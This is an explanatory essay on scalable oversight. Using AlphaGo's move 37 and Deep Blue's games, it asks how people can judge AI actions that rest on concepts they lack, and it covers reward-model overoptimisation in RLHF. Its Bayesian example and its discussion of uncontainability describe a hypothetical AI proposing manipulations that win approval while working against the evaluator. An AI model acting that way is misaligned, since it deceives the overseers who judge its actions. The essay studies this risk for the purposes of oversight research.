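# How people can judge AI actions that rest on concepts they do not have

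## Move 37 and what it means to lack a concept

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems ask people to approve or refuse what a system proposes to do, and they train systems on people's scores so that the systems produce more of what scored well. Both practices require a person, the evaluator, to tell good actions from bad ones. Evaluators can usually do this when the action is a summary of a news story or a short piece of code. It is harder when the reasons for an action depend on a distinction the evaluator does not have, called a missing concept. The evaluator may then reject a brilliant action as an error or approve one that works against them. More time or data would not help, because the evaluator would keep sorting the data into the same categories. Researchers working on remedies call their field scalable oversight or amplified oversight, which means using AI help so that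 a person can judge an action as well as if they understood all the AI's reasons for it.

The standard example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. The thirty-seventh move of the second game looked like a blunder to the professional commentators. AlphaGo won the game, and "move 37" has since become shorthand for an AI idea that no human would have had. People exaggerate this story a good deal, but the match is still a good place to start because observers misjudged several of its moves, for different reasons.

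### Go, and how AlphaGo learned it

*Go wins for Google AI program* (Banks, 2016) traces Go to China some 2,500 years ago. The rules are simple. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an intersection of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player who completely surrounds enemy stones removes them. At the end each side counts its territory, roughly the area that its stones occupy and enclose. In this match White received 7.5 extra points for moving second, so no game could end in a tie. Territory is easiest to make near the edge of the board, because the edge forms part of the boundary, and the outer three lines on each side hold 192 of the 361 intersections.

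A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre. The opponent normally pushes along underneath and collects territory at the edge, while the attacker gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Players had long thought this a reasonable trade against a stone on the third line from the edge, since the opponent gains only a thin strip. Against a stone on the fourth line the strip is thicker, and the conventional view was that the attacker gives away too much territory.

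AlphaGo learned Go in stages. DeepMind's team first trained a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, on about 30 million moves from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on an internet server. For any position, the network gave each legal move a probability, and training adjusted the numbers to raise the probability of the move the human had played. The trained network correctly predicted the human's move 57% of the time in games it had not been trained on.

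Imitating human players mostly reproduces their play. The next stage used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes those that earned a higher reward more likely. Versions of the network played each other, and the reward z was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Few tasks outside games have a reward this exact. After each game, the training procedure shifted the network's adjustable numbers ρ in proportion to z · ∂log p(a|s)/∂ρ, where p(a|s) is the probability that the network had given to the move a that it played in position s. This made every move the winner had played slightly more likely and the loser's moves slightly less likely. Good moves in lost games also became less likely, but such errors average out over very many games. The resulting network beat the purely imitative one in 80% of their games. Silver (2016) and his colleagues at DeepMind describe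 this stage as a shift towards "the correct goal of winning games" and away from accurately predicting human moves. Another network then learned from 30 million games of this self-play to look at a position and estimate who would win.

During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a search. For each candidate move, the search kept a running average of the winning chances in the lines it had explored and added a bonus proportional to P/(1+N), where P is the initial weight a network gave the move and N is the number of times the search had already tried it. A move with a large initial weight is explored early, but the search keeps returning to it only if the results are good, because the bonus shrinks with every visit. According to an interview published by the University of Toronto, the initial weights resemble human preferences, but the search can override them when an unlikely move leads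 to better outcomes, as it did with move 37.

### Game two

On 10 March 2016 AlphaGo was playing black. Lee had just placed a white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, to stake out that side. AlphaGo replied with a shoulder hit at P10, on the fifth line.

Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank (9 dan), was explaining the game to an English-speaking audience. He put the stone on his demonstration board, then moved it because he thought the person relaying the moves had made a mistake. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an account of the game by a less expert spectator, Redmond suggested P7 as a more normal move that would have supported the black stones in the lower right corner. At first, P10 looked to the spectator like a beginner's move that let White firm up the whole right side. Lee left his chair with his clock running and used more than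 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before he answered.

The commentators first thought move 37 was a misclick, then could not understand it and said "this is known to be bad", and finally admired it. Redmond later called it creative and unique, and An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, called it a rare and intriguing shoulder hit. The position on the board had not changed much in the meantime. Their evidence for the move was that AlphaGo had won the day before and seemed to be doing well again. If an amateur student had played the same stone, they would probably have stopped at "known to be bad".

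Some people looked for reasons in the position. Kierulf's *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016), written on the day of the game, connected move 37 with AlphaGo's earlier unusual play. At move 15, AlphaGo had made a forcing threat in the lower right that players usually save for much later and never play before extending along the bottom. It added that extension at move 29. In Kierulf's reading, the shoulder hit at move 37 made these moves work together, and AlphaGo ended with ten points of territory there.

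Lee resigned after 211 moves and said that he had never felt he was in the lead, but that does not show that move 37 beat him. Redmond, who went over the game with the American Go E-Journal the next day, thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game, when Lee played a few slack moves and AlphaGo built up an advantage almost unnoticed. An Younggil thought that control had changed hands several times. He called Lee's answer to the shoulder hit "exquisite" and used "brilliant" only for three much later moves, 151, 157 and 159.

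Redmond also gave the famous number about move 37 in that conversation. He said that one of the programmers had looked in AlphaGo's files and found a likelihood of something like one in ten thousand, at the edge of what the search considered at all, and that further analysis had then made the move AlphaGo's first choice. Google's summary of the match stated the figure more exactly, as a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played the move. This is almost certainly the initial weight P. If so, it is the probability assigned by a network that had learned to imitate strong amateurs on the internet, which makes it weak evidence about professionals and no evidence about whether the move was good. Google gave the same figure for a move that Lee himself played in game four.

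### Move 167

A clearer case of a missing concept came later in the same game. At move 167, AlphaGo played a stone that gave up points and seemed to give Lee a chance of winning, and commentators called it a blatant mistake. An Younggil later suggested that a move from AlphaGo that looks slack might be "a declaration of victory".

His reading depends on how AlphaGo was rewarded. Its training counted wins and losses and ignored their size. One of its creators gave the example of a choice between a line of play that wins by 20 points with probability 80% and another that wins by 1.5 points with probability 99%. The program takes the second because it is more likely to win. A player who maximises the average margin could choose differently. If either line, when it goes wrong, ends in a loss by 10 points, the first has an average margin of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14 points and the second 0.99 ×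 1.5 − 0.01 × 10 ≈ 1.4 points, so that player takes the first.

Irpan (2016) objected to the usual telling of this example because it suggests that AlphaGo looks at the margin and decides that it is unimportant. AlphaGo compares only 80% and 99%, and points matter only to the extent that they have already changed those percentages.

Human players use the margin as a measurable proxy for winning. This is sensible because people miscalculate, and a lead of 20 points survives an error that would erase a lead of 1.5. So commentators have good grounds for calling it a mistake when a human player gives up points. At move 167, the commentators applied the same proxy to a player for whom it did not hold.

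The concept behind move 167 had been in print for twelve years when the commentators needed it. Chen (2004) noted that programs that searched the whole board had almost always tried to maximise territory. He wrote that this would make sense for players who gamble at a dollar a point, but that in a tournament a win by one point is as good as a win by a hundred, so programs should maximise the probability of winning. A concept can therefore be missing for one evaluator and familiar to another, as this one was to specialists in computer Go.

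Once people know the rule, they can immediately see that the move may not have been a blunder. The rule removes a reason for condemning slack moves, but it does not show that this one was safe, because a program that had gone wrong could play a move that looked the same.

### What stronger programs make of move 37

The strongest version of the legend comes from Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 in October 2015. In a text that accompanies Google Arts & Culture's *Scene from AlphaGo Movie* (2017), he wrote that move 37 went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced human player would ever have played it. Some players doubted this at the time. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, RobertJasiek pointed to Takemiya, a 9-dan professional who had played reducing moves from as high as the sixth line and let his opponents have fourth-line territory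 in return. RobertJasiek thought Takemiya would have approved of the move.

Anyone can now check move 37 with KataGo, a freely available Go program stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. KataGo's main developer reports that one of its recent networks gives the move about 25% of the initial weight, before any search. AlphaGo's model of human play had put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. KataGo's network learned from self-play instead, so the gap mainly shows how much the habits of human players in 2016 differed from those of a program trained only to win.

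The developer also plays down the move's importance, noting that KataGo's evaluation of the game hardly changes across move 37 and the two or three moves after it. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. Another Go player reports that stronger engines score the move as very good but short of optimal, and that Lee's reply at move 38 is the one KataGo would have chosen. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a commentary based on KataGo's analysis, reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange of stones first and then played the same move. Engines therefore do not rate move 37 best, but the difference is a minor one about the order of moves and near-equal alternatives. The surprise may have hurt Lee more than the move itself did, much as Garry Kasparov is supposed to have read too much into an odd move by the chess computer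 Deep Blue in 1997.

It is harder to say what the move was good for. According to KataGo's developer, it involves no critical tactics, and it has few plausible continuations, which lead to obvious shapes. The difficulty is judging whether those shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, given everything else on the board, and neither a person nor a program can settle that by calculation. Professionals in 2016 had no feeling that this kind of exchange could be good in this kind of position. If professionals today feel differently, that comes mostly from practice with engines and less from any reason they could state. The developer thinks nobody could give a practical explanation of the move in words, or at least not one that does more than stop people asking. Kierulf's account of how the shoulder hit rescued the forcing threat at move 15 may well be right, but a player who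 has read it still does not know when to try the next fifth-line shoulder hit.

### Game four

Three days after move 37, AlphaGo lost a game to Lee. Lee, playing White, took territory along the edges and let AlphaGo build up the centre, then invaded late. Commentators had begun to think his position hopeless when, at move 78, he wedged a stone into the middle of AlphaGo's formation. AlphaGo replied poorly at move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at 70%. The estimate dropped sharply at move 87, and AlphaGo played a series of very bad moves from then until move 101. Lee had the lead by move 92. AlphaGo resigned after move 180, as it was set to do when its estimate fell below 20%.

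Experts misjudged Lee's move too, by overrating it. Gu Li, a Chinese 9-dan professional, called move 78 divine. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reports that Redmond called it really brilliant on the day. Garlock's *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016) reports that by the next day, after a careful review, Redmond was convinced that the move did not actually work. It had won the game only because AlphaGo answered it wrongly. When apetresc raised the question on a Go forum in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), another player reported that two of the commentators had also failed to make the wedge, move 78, work against correct play. A contributor to the discussion named L10 as a better answer than AlphaGo's K10, but maintained that the wedge was still the best move Lee had.

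Viewers had spent the week learning to distrust their own sense of what a mistake looks like, but moves 87 to 101, unlike move 167, were the mistakes they appeared to be. Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, picks out moves 87 and 161 of this game as threats that Lee could easily refute. Such threats lose points or at least spoil later opportunities. He links AlphaGo's collapse to the aim that explains move 167, maximising the chance of winning. This aim produced strong play while the chance was good, but the quality of the moves fell when the chance dropped. If a loss by 30 points is no worse than a loss by one, a program that is behind gives up nothing, by its own measure, when it loses points on a threat that succeeds only if the opponent overlooks the answer. Against a player of Lee's strength that was a very bad gamble, and it used up chances that AlphaGo might have needed.

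David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, blamed the original slip at move 79 on the search. This type of search cuts off lines that look irrelevant, and occasionally it cuts the one that matters. So an evaluator who knew only about winning probabilities could have excused both AlphaGo's slack moves in game two and its terrible ones in game four.

Even DeepMind did not always know whether a move by AlphaGo was a mistake or a creative new move. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Demis Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, wrote that an early move in game five, which AlphaGo won, "looked like a mistake, but could have been a creative and effective new move". He also said AlphaGo had made a "bad mistake" early in that game, apparently about the same episode.

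### Three gaps

Sometimes an evaluator lacks information, meaning some fact about the case that would settle the question. Go nearly eliminates this gap because the players and spectators all see the whole board. The one thing spectators could not see was AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances. After game two, according to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said that the program had been confident of victory from the midway point, though the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. If the commentators had seen that estimate, they would have changed their predictions immediately, but they still would not have known what was good about Black's position.

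Sometimes an evaluator has all the facts and concepts needed to judge an action but lacks the time or skill to work out the answer. Move 78 is an example. On the Sunday of the game, Redmond understood wedges, captures and the strength of the surrounding stones, but he reversed his opinion of the move only after a day studying the variations. A player better at reading variations would have reached the same conclusion sooner.

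To tell whether an evaluator lacks a concept rather than time or information, we can give them as much time as they like and every fact they know how to ask for. If they lack a concept, their judgment does not improve. For example, a commentator who thinks the purpose of a move is to gain points could spend a week recounting the board after move 167. They would learn exactly how many points AlphaGo gave up, and would become more confident in their wrong judgment of the move.

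In a game like Go, the line between calculation and concept is not perfectly sharp. The board is finite, so a player with unlimited time could in principle search every continuation to the end and would need no concepts. "More time would not help" therefore has to mean that no amount of time the evaluator could really have would help. Concepts stand in for calculations that are too long to carry out. Redmond's guess about AlphaGo's mistake in game five is an example in which the machine lacked the concept. He thought AlphaGo might have missed the "tombstone squeeze", a long and difficult sequence to work out from scratch, which human players learn to recognise at a glance as a pattern.

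In that sense, move 37 illustrates a missing concept, though a modest one. The professionals had full information, and the variations were short enough for them to read. They lacked a sense of what the resulting positions were worth, and no practical amount of reading would have given it to them. But they knew the shoulder hit itself, and according to the forum player, at least one of their predecessors had played moves in the same spirit. KataGo's developer places the move on a continuum with moves that a top professional finds and a strong amateur would not consider. The later analysis does not support the claims that the move was decisive and unique. The popular story, in which an alien idea that no human can grasp defeats the best human player, depends on both claims.

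The third depends on what one means by understanding. The idea behind move 167 can be stated in one sentence, and a commentator who hears it can apply it to the next slack move. Nobody has stated the idea behind move 37 this way, and if KataGo's developer is right, it may not be possible, even for people who now play moves like it.

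## Why brilliance, error and manipulation can look the same

In May 1997, nineteen years before move 37, world chess champion Garry Kasparov misjudged IBM's chess supercomputer Deep Blue in three different ways in two days. He had beaten it 4–2 in 1996, but IBM improved the machine and it won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½. The odd moves in the first two games of the rematch were separate, and Kasparov misjudged each for a different reason, though popular accounts often run them together.

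Kasparov won game one. On move 44, when Deep Blue was already losing, it moved a rook to the far side of the board (44...Rd1) with no apparent purpose. According to *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, the move puzzled him and he attributed it to "superior intelligence". The usual explanation now is that a bug left the program unable to choose a move, so it fell back on a fail-safe, though this remains an allegation. The statistician Nate Silver has suggested that Kasparov's new respect for the machine then led him to lose game two. That is plausible, but it is a guess about Kasparov's state of mind.

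In game two, the next day, Deep Blue could have won two pawns with its queen. Instead, on move 37, it placed a bishop on e4, in front of a pawn that Black wanted to advance. Taking the pawns would have allowed that advance and given Black strong counterplay, whereas the bishop move left Black with a losing position. Kasparov and many others thought that no computer would pass up material for such a quiet move. He accused IBM of cheating, alleging that a grandmaster was behind the move.

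In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, described changes that make 37.Be4 less mysterious. Between the matches, his team roughly doubled Deep Blue's speed and enabled its chips to recognise more patterns in a position and assign values to them. A program that assigns values to patterns as well as pawns can decline to take pawns without human help. Campbell did not discuss 37.Be4, so his account shows only that the machine could have found it. Nobody has shown that a person intervened during the game. Grandmasters had played practice games against Deep Blue and helped the team find its weaknesses, so the machine did contain some human chess knowledge, but the team had added it before the game.

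Deep Blue then made a real mistake. On move 44, with its king in check from Kasparov's queen, it moved the king to the wrong square (44.Kf1). Kasparov resigned a move later, without making Deep Blue prove that it could win. By the next morning his friends had found that he could have played 45...Qe3, aiming for a draw by repeatedly checking the exposed white king. Their main line ran 46.Qxd6 Re8 47.h4 h5. Most accounts therefore call the final position a draw. It probably was, but the evidence is a set of analysed variations, and nobody could search every continuation with twenty pieces and pawns still on the board.

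### A thousand invented proposals

Kasparov was the strongest chess player in the world and could see the whole board, but he could not tell by looking at a move whether deep calculation, a bug or a hidden human had produced it. Bayes' rule shows why this is hard. After seeing some evidence, an evaluator should weight each explanation in proportion to its earlier weight multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the explanation is true.

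Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI proposes 1,000 actions to an evaluator who lacks the concept that the AI's reasons depend on. Of these, 900 are brilliant, 80 are errors, and 20 are manipulations, which the AI chose because they would win approval even though they work against the evaluator. Brilliant actions and errors break the same rules that the evaluator believes in, so each kind looks wrong to the evaluator 80% of the time. Manipulations look wrong only 10% of the time, because the AI chose them to look right.

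| Type of action | Proposals | Chance of looking wrong | Look wrong | Look fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant | 900 | 0.8 | 720 (91.6%) | 180 (84.1%) |
| Error | 80 | 0.8 | 64 (8.1%) | 16 (7.5%) |
| Manipulation | 20 | 0.1 | 2 (0.3%) | 18 (8.4%) |
| Total | 1,000 | | 786 | 214 |

Brilliant actions outnumber errors by 11.25 to 1 among all proposals, and the ratio is the same among those that look wrong to the evaluator and those that look fine. The evaluator's impression therefore doesn't help separate brilliance from error. For manipulation, the impression is misleading, because manipulations make up 2% of all proposals but 8.4% of those that look fine.

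An evaluator who approves only actions that look fine lets through 34 bad actions instead of 100, but also rejects 720 of the 900 brilliant ones. As a result, 16% of the approved actions are bad, compared with 10% of the original set. If an error does about as much harm as a brilliant action does good, and a manipulation does twenty times as much harm as an error, the best policy on these numbers is to approve everything that looks wrong and refuse everything that looks fine. Nobody should adopt this policy, because an AI that wanted approval from such an evaluator would propose manipulations that look wrong.

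Errors are hard to spot mainly because the evaluator lacks the concept. If the evaluator had it, brilliant actions might look wrong only 10% of the time. With the other rates unchanged, 90 brilliant actions, 64 errors and 2 manipulations would then look wrong. An action that looks wrong would have a 41% chance of being an error, up from 8%, and would deserve a second look. Among the actions that look fine, 2.1% would be manipulations, close to their share of all actions. In this example, the concept keeps the evaluator from rejecting most good actions but does not help expose manipulation.

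Assuming that errors and brilliant actions are equally likely to look wrong is a simplification. Some errors look worse than any brilliant action would, as AlphaGo's did when it collapsed in game four. But a small difference does not help much. If errors looked wrong 90% of the time and brilliant actions 80%, one evaluator's report that an action looked wrong would lower the ratio of brilliant actions to errors only from 11.25:1 to 10:1. It would take 21 independent evaluators, all reporting that the action looked wrong, to make the two about equally likely. Evaluators who learned from the same teachers and books are not independent, since they lack the same concept.

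When an action's appearance reveals so little, evaluators judge it mostly by what they already believed. Professionals came to accept move 37 largely because AlphaGo had been winning. Kasparov, by contrast, misjudged 37.Be4 because he had an outdated belief that computers would grab material when they could. He badly underestimated how likely a computer was to play such a move, so human intervention seemed the obvious explanation.

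### The air conditioner in the eleventh century

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds (*Cognitive uncontainability*, 2015). This is usually because the agent is smarter than they are. For example, anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue could play chess as well as Deep Blue. But he notes that an agent less competent than a person can also be unpredictable, because it searches among options that people rarely consider. He thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms can be seen this way. Surprise alone is therefore poor evidence of superior ability.

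In strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent also knows facts that people do not, and uses them to form strategies that people "wouldn't be able to recognize in advance as successful". Yudkowsky's example is a person in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. Running river water over the surfaces of the house would make sense to them, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not unless someone ran the machine or explained it.

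An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, releases that heat outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which cools it enough to absorb heat from the room. Someone who does not know about these effects sees a hot coil in a device meant to cool a house. The companion entry *strong uncontainability* gives the same example with a 10th-century observer, who might even imagine the exact blueprint by chance. They would still not expect it to work until they learned how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

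Suppose the same observer sees sketches of three machines: one that works, one with a valve in the wrong place, and one that cools the room well but leaks a poisonous gas into it. The observer has no grounds for preferring any of the three. In terms of Bayes' rule, each sketch is about equally likely to look the way it does to them whether the machine is good, broken or deadly.

The thought experiment assumes that nobody runs the machine or explains it. If someone ran it, the observer could notice the room getting colder without knowing any physics, although they might not notice the gas in time. So Yudkowsky's claim is about judging the machine in advance, and does not imply that the observer could never learn the physics. The companion entry leaves open whether some useful ideas are impossible for humans to understand, in the way that an air conditioner is impossible for a chimpanzee to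 understand.

The strength of the claim also depends on the subject. No agent is uncontainable at tic-tac-toe, because people can play it perfectly too. Chemistry is well enough understood that even an arbitrarily clever agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology is a much worse case, because it is complicated and people keep finding surprising ways to exploit it. This is a problem for anyone relying on human approval, which an AI could win through manipulation. The entry also gives a historical argument: people in the 10th century could not have recognised the methods other people used in the 20th, and there is no clear reason why our generation should be the first to know all the relevant laws. That is a reasonable argument that such strategies exist, but it doesn't show how often an AI would need them for the tasks people set.

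### Whether checking is easier than finding

The air conditioner would be less worrying if checking a solution were usually easier than finding it. Many researchers think it is. Jan Leike, who works on AI alignment, states the principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluation is easier than generation. A person reading a large code base will miss subtle bugs, but if a second model points out a suspected bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it would have been. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to write a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

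John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people get the intuition that checking is easier than finding from a biased sample. Much of that intuition comes from P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and the conjecture is that some of them are hard to solve. On his reading, it therefore supports the intuition only for problems where checking is easy. His counterexample is finding a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Anyone can write such a program in one line, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

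Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, replied that this compares two different tasks. Making a pile of sand more than six inches tall is easy, because you can make it twelve inches tall, but deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies is very hard. A sensible customer who receives the borderline pile asks for a taller one, and a customer who receives a program that might not halt can likewise ask for one that obviously does. Christiano's evidence was that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

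Wentworth answered that sending back borderline cases does not protect against an opponent who looks for cases that only seem clear. He also thought reviewing looks easy only because reviewers may miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if overlooking a flaw carried the death penalty. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that penalty either. He argued that handing over work requires only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat. He conceded that finding a hidden flaw in software is very hard, but thought that confirming a correct report of one is easy. He had looked at entries to a contest for programs with concealed malicious behaviour, and lay readers could quickly recognise the trick once someone showed it to them.

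Another participant defended the optimistic view with a mathematical argument. If a procedure solves every case of a problem, a checker can run it too, so checking need never be harder than solving. This is correct, but it does not help an evaluator who lacks the concept, because they do not have the procedure.

Yudkowsky held that humans could not check the most important things an AI might propose. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, replied that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in practically every area of research and development, though he added that this was not part of his central plan for making AI safe. He also questioned how common missing concepts will be, since AI systems may understand much the same things as people, only slightly better or faster. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, nevertheless treated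 ease of checking as the main source of their disagreements. Wentworth expects that most of the goods in his house have flaws he would have paid to remove had he known what to look for.

### A cardboard hose

Wentworth had by then tested his view on a household air conditioner. In *Preregistration*, Wentworth (2022) explained the problem with portable single-hose models. They cool some of the air in a room and use the rest to carry heat out through a window, which lowers the pressure in the room and draws in warm air from outside. Buyers feel the cold air from the machine and do not blame it for the warm draught elsewhere. A second hose that brings in outdoor air to carry off the heat would fix this for at most $20 on a $300 to $500 machine, yet a single-hose model had top ratings on Amazon.

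Christiano doubted that the flaw was so serious. He cited official efficiency ratings and a comparison by the review site Wirecutter that found little difference between the designs. Both checks were weaker than they looked. Wirecutter had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine. The official rating gave 80% of its weight to conditions in which the outdoor air was just 3°F warmer than the room, so a warm draught hardly mattered.

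His estimate of the loss came from physics. Each unit of air that the machine blows out carries away heat in proportion to (exhaust temperature − indoor temperature), and a unit of outdoor air replaces it, bringing back heat in proportion to (outdoor temperature − indoor temperature). The fraction of the cooling that leakage undoes is therefore

(outdoor − indoor) / (exhaust − indoor).

Christiano estimated the loss at 25–30% in typical use, so a second hose would widen the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature by 33–43% (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 and 1/0.70 ≈ 1.43). Wentworth was about 90% confident that the gap would grow by at least 50%, and his best guess was that it would double.

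In June 2022 he attached a cardboard duct to his own machine and hung thermometers around the room. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that with the fan on low, the room was 20.6°F cooler than outdoors with one hose and 22.7°F cooler with two, a gain of 10%. On high, the figures were 18.7°F and 22.2°F, a gain of 19%, and both men had predicted larger gains.

But the room was also 13.1°F cooler than outdoors with the machine switched off, probably because the neighbouring rooms were cool. Wentworth therefore compared indoor temperatures with those in the switched-off test, and found that on high the machine cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two. This doubling matched his original guess, and roughly matched Christiano's formula when he used the temperatures he had measured. He rightly warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had chosen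 it after seeing the data. Subtracting 13.1°F from the earlier figures instead gives 5.6°F and 9.1°F, a ratio of about 1.6. Wentworth preferred his own method because the outdoor temperature had changed during the day.

An engineer who had shipped consumer products objected to the whole example. The single-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, which is colder than most people want. Two-hose models were already on sale, and buyers who preferred the cheaper kind might have judged their needs correctly and overlooked nothing that mattered to them.

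The test partly supports both sides. It needed only some cardboard and a few thermometers, far less than designing an air conditioner, so checking was easier than making. But checking was still hard: reviewers and a government rating had missed most of the effect, and two capable people who had argued about it for weeks both predicted the official outcome wrongly. The missing idea was simply that air leaving a room must be replaced. Everyone involved understood this as soon as someone mentioned it, so the example concerns buyers who didn't think of the right question, not buyers who could never have understood the answer.

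### Which actions each argument covers

Checking a solution can be easier than finding one and still be too hard for the evaluator to do well. A refrigerator may have faults that its owner will never discover, but the owner would still do better to buy one than to build one. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how hard checking is with how it compares to finding. Christiano mostly argues that checking is easier than finding, while Wentworth's examples mostly show that checking is hard.

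Christiano's argument is strongest for flaws that a person can confirm once someone points them out. Deep Blue's king move was such a flaw. Kasparov missed the draw during the game, but endless checking is familiar to every serious player, and his friends could show him the line. The argument also covers tasks where the evaluator can refuse anything unclear without losing much. Later programs found options about as good as AlphaGo's move 37, so an overseer who had vetoed it and asked for something more conventional would have lost little. An overseer who vetoed Deep Blue's 37.Be4 would have lost more, because the obvious way to win pawns gave Kasparov counterplay.

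Wentworth's argument applies to actions that are good only if they have no flaws. A reviewer can confirm and fix one security hole after another and still not know that the program is safe. The argument is also strong when someone is hiding the flaw, or when the evaluator cannot describe what they want in enough detail to test for it. A commenter on his 2024 essay argued that in such cases making something yourself can be easier than checking someone else's work, because you can stick to methods you understand, while other people may use any method.

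Christiano's best argument faces a difficulty when an action rests on a concept people lack, because they can need that same concept to confirm a reported flaw. A truthful assistant could tell the 11th-century observer that the second machine will not cool the house because the gas never gets a chance to expand. The observer could not check this, and would have just as much reason to believe a lying assistant who said it about the working machine. Christiano asked for a real example in software, a vulnerability that people find hard to recognise even after someone has explained it, and said he had seen none. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases if they existed. Christiano answered that, in software, whoever claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by breaking into the system.

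## Training an AI on the approval of an evaluator who lacks the concept

Kasparov's opinion of Deep Blue's moves had no effect on how it played, but most chatbots are trained partly on people's opinions of their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to score or compare a model's outputs. They train a second program, the reward model, to predict these judgments, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The model therefore learns to avoid the kinds of action that evaluators underrate and to produce more of the kinds they overrate. A Go program trained on the approval of the 2016 commentators would probably have stopped playing fifth-line shoulder hits.

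### The best of 1,000 candidates

An evaluator's score for an action is S = V + X, where V is the action's true value and X is the evaluator's error. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 actions and training keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that V and X are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. All quantities are in standard deviations of V, so about two thirds of the actions have a value between −1 and 1.

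An evaluator who makes no errors picks the best action, which has a value of about 3.2. Now let the errors spread three times as widely as the values. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16, and the winning score is about 3.24 × 3.16 ≈ 10. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of that score is real:

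E[V | S = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Here the fraction is 1/10, so the evaluator's favourite has a value of about 1, which is a little better than average, and the other 9 points of its score are error. The table repeats the calculation for other error spreads and for a million candidates.

| Spread of error | Winning score, 1,000 candidates | Its value | Winning score, 1,000,000 candidates | Its value |
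|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.0 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 33 | 0.3 | 49 | 0.5 |

This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form regressional Goodhart, or the optimizer's curse. An evaluator who knew the spread of their errors could divide every score by ten and get estimates that are right on average, but the same action would still score highest, because dividing adds no information. An evaluator who lacks a concept usually doesn't know the spread either.

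Under these assumptions, approval is a weak guide but never a harmful one. The candidate the evaluator approves of most is always better than average, and choosing from more candidates always helps. Both conclusions can be wrong if the assumptions don't hold.

### Errors that are not independent noise

Gao and colleagues tested this in practice, using a large reward model as the evaluator because human judgments are expensive. They treated its scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate it, typically on 90,000 comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on an imitation, either by choosing the best of up to 60,000 answers or by reinforcement learning. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. Independent normal errors cannot produce that fall, so the simple model was wrong in some way.

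More comparisons reduced the damage in this experiment, where the evaluator was right by definition and only the imitation made errors. This helps developers whose evaluators judge well. But more comparisons do little to make up for a concept the evaluator lacks, because they produce a more accurate copy of the evaluator's misjudgments.

The simple model can fail when extreme errors are more common. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the usual safeguard in RLHF, a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. If errors are light-tailed and independent of value, relaxing the penalty makes value rise without limit, provided that value itself has no upper bound. If errors are heavy-tailed, a system can earn an arbitrarily high score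 with no more value than the original model, because a rare output with a huge error is enough. This proves that such systems exist, but not that training would find one. The two public reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring, but they thought that independence fails in practice.

Later results disagree less than they seem to about how much it matters when error depends on value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that this dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both value and error have light tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) constructs a case in which expected value falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same spread at every level of true value. In that case, the errors have heavier tails at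 some levels of value than at others.

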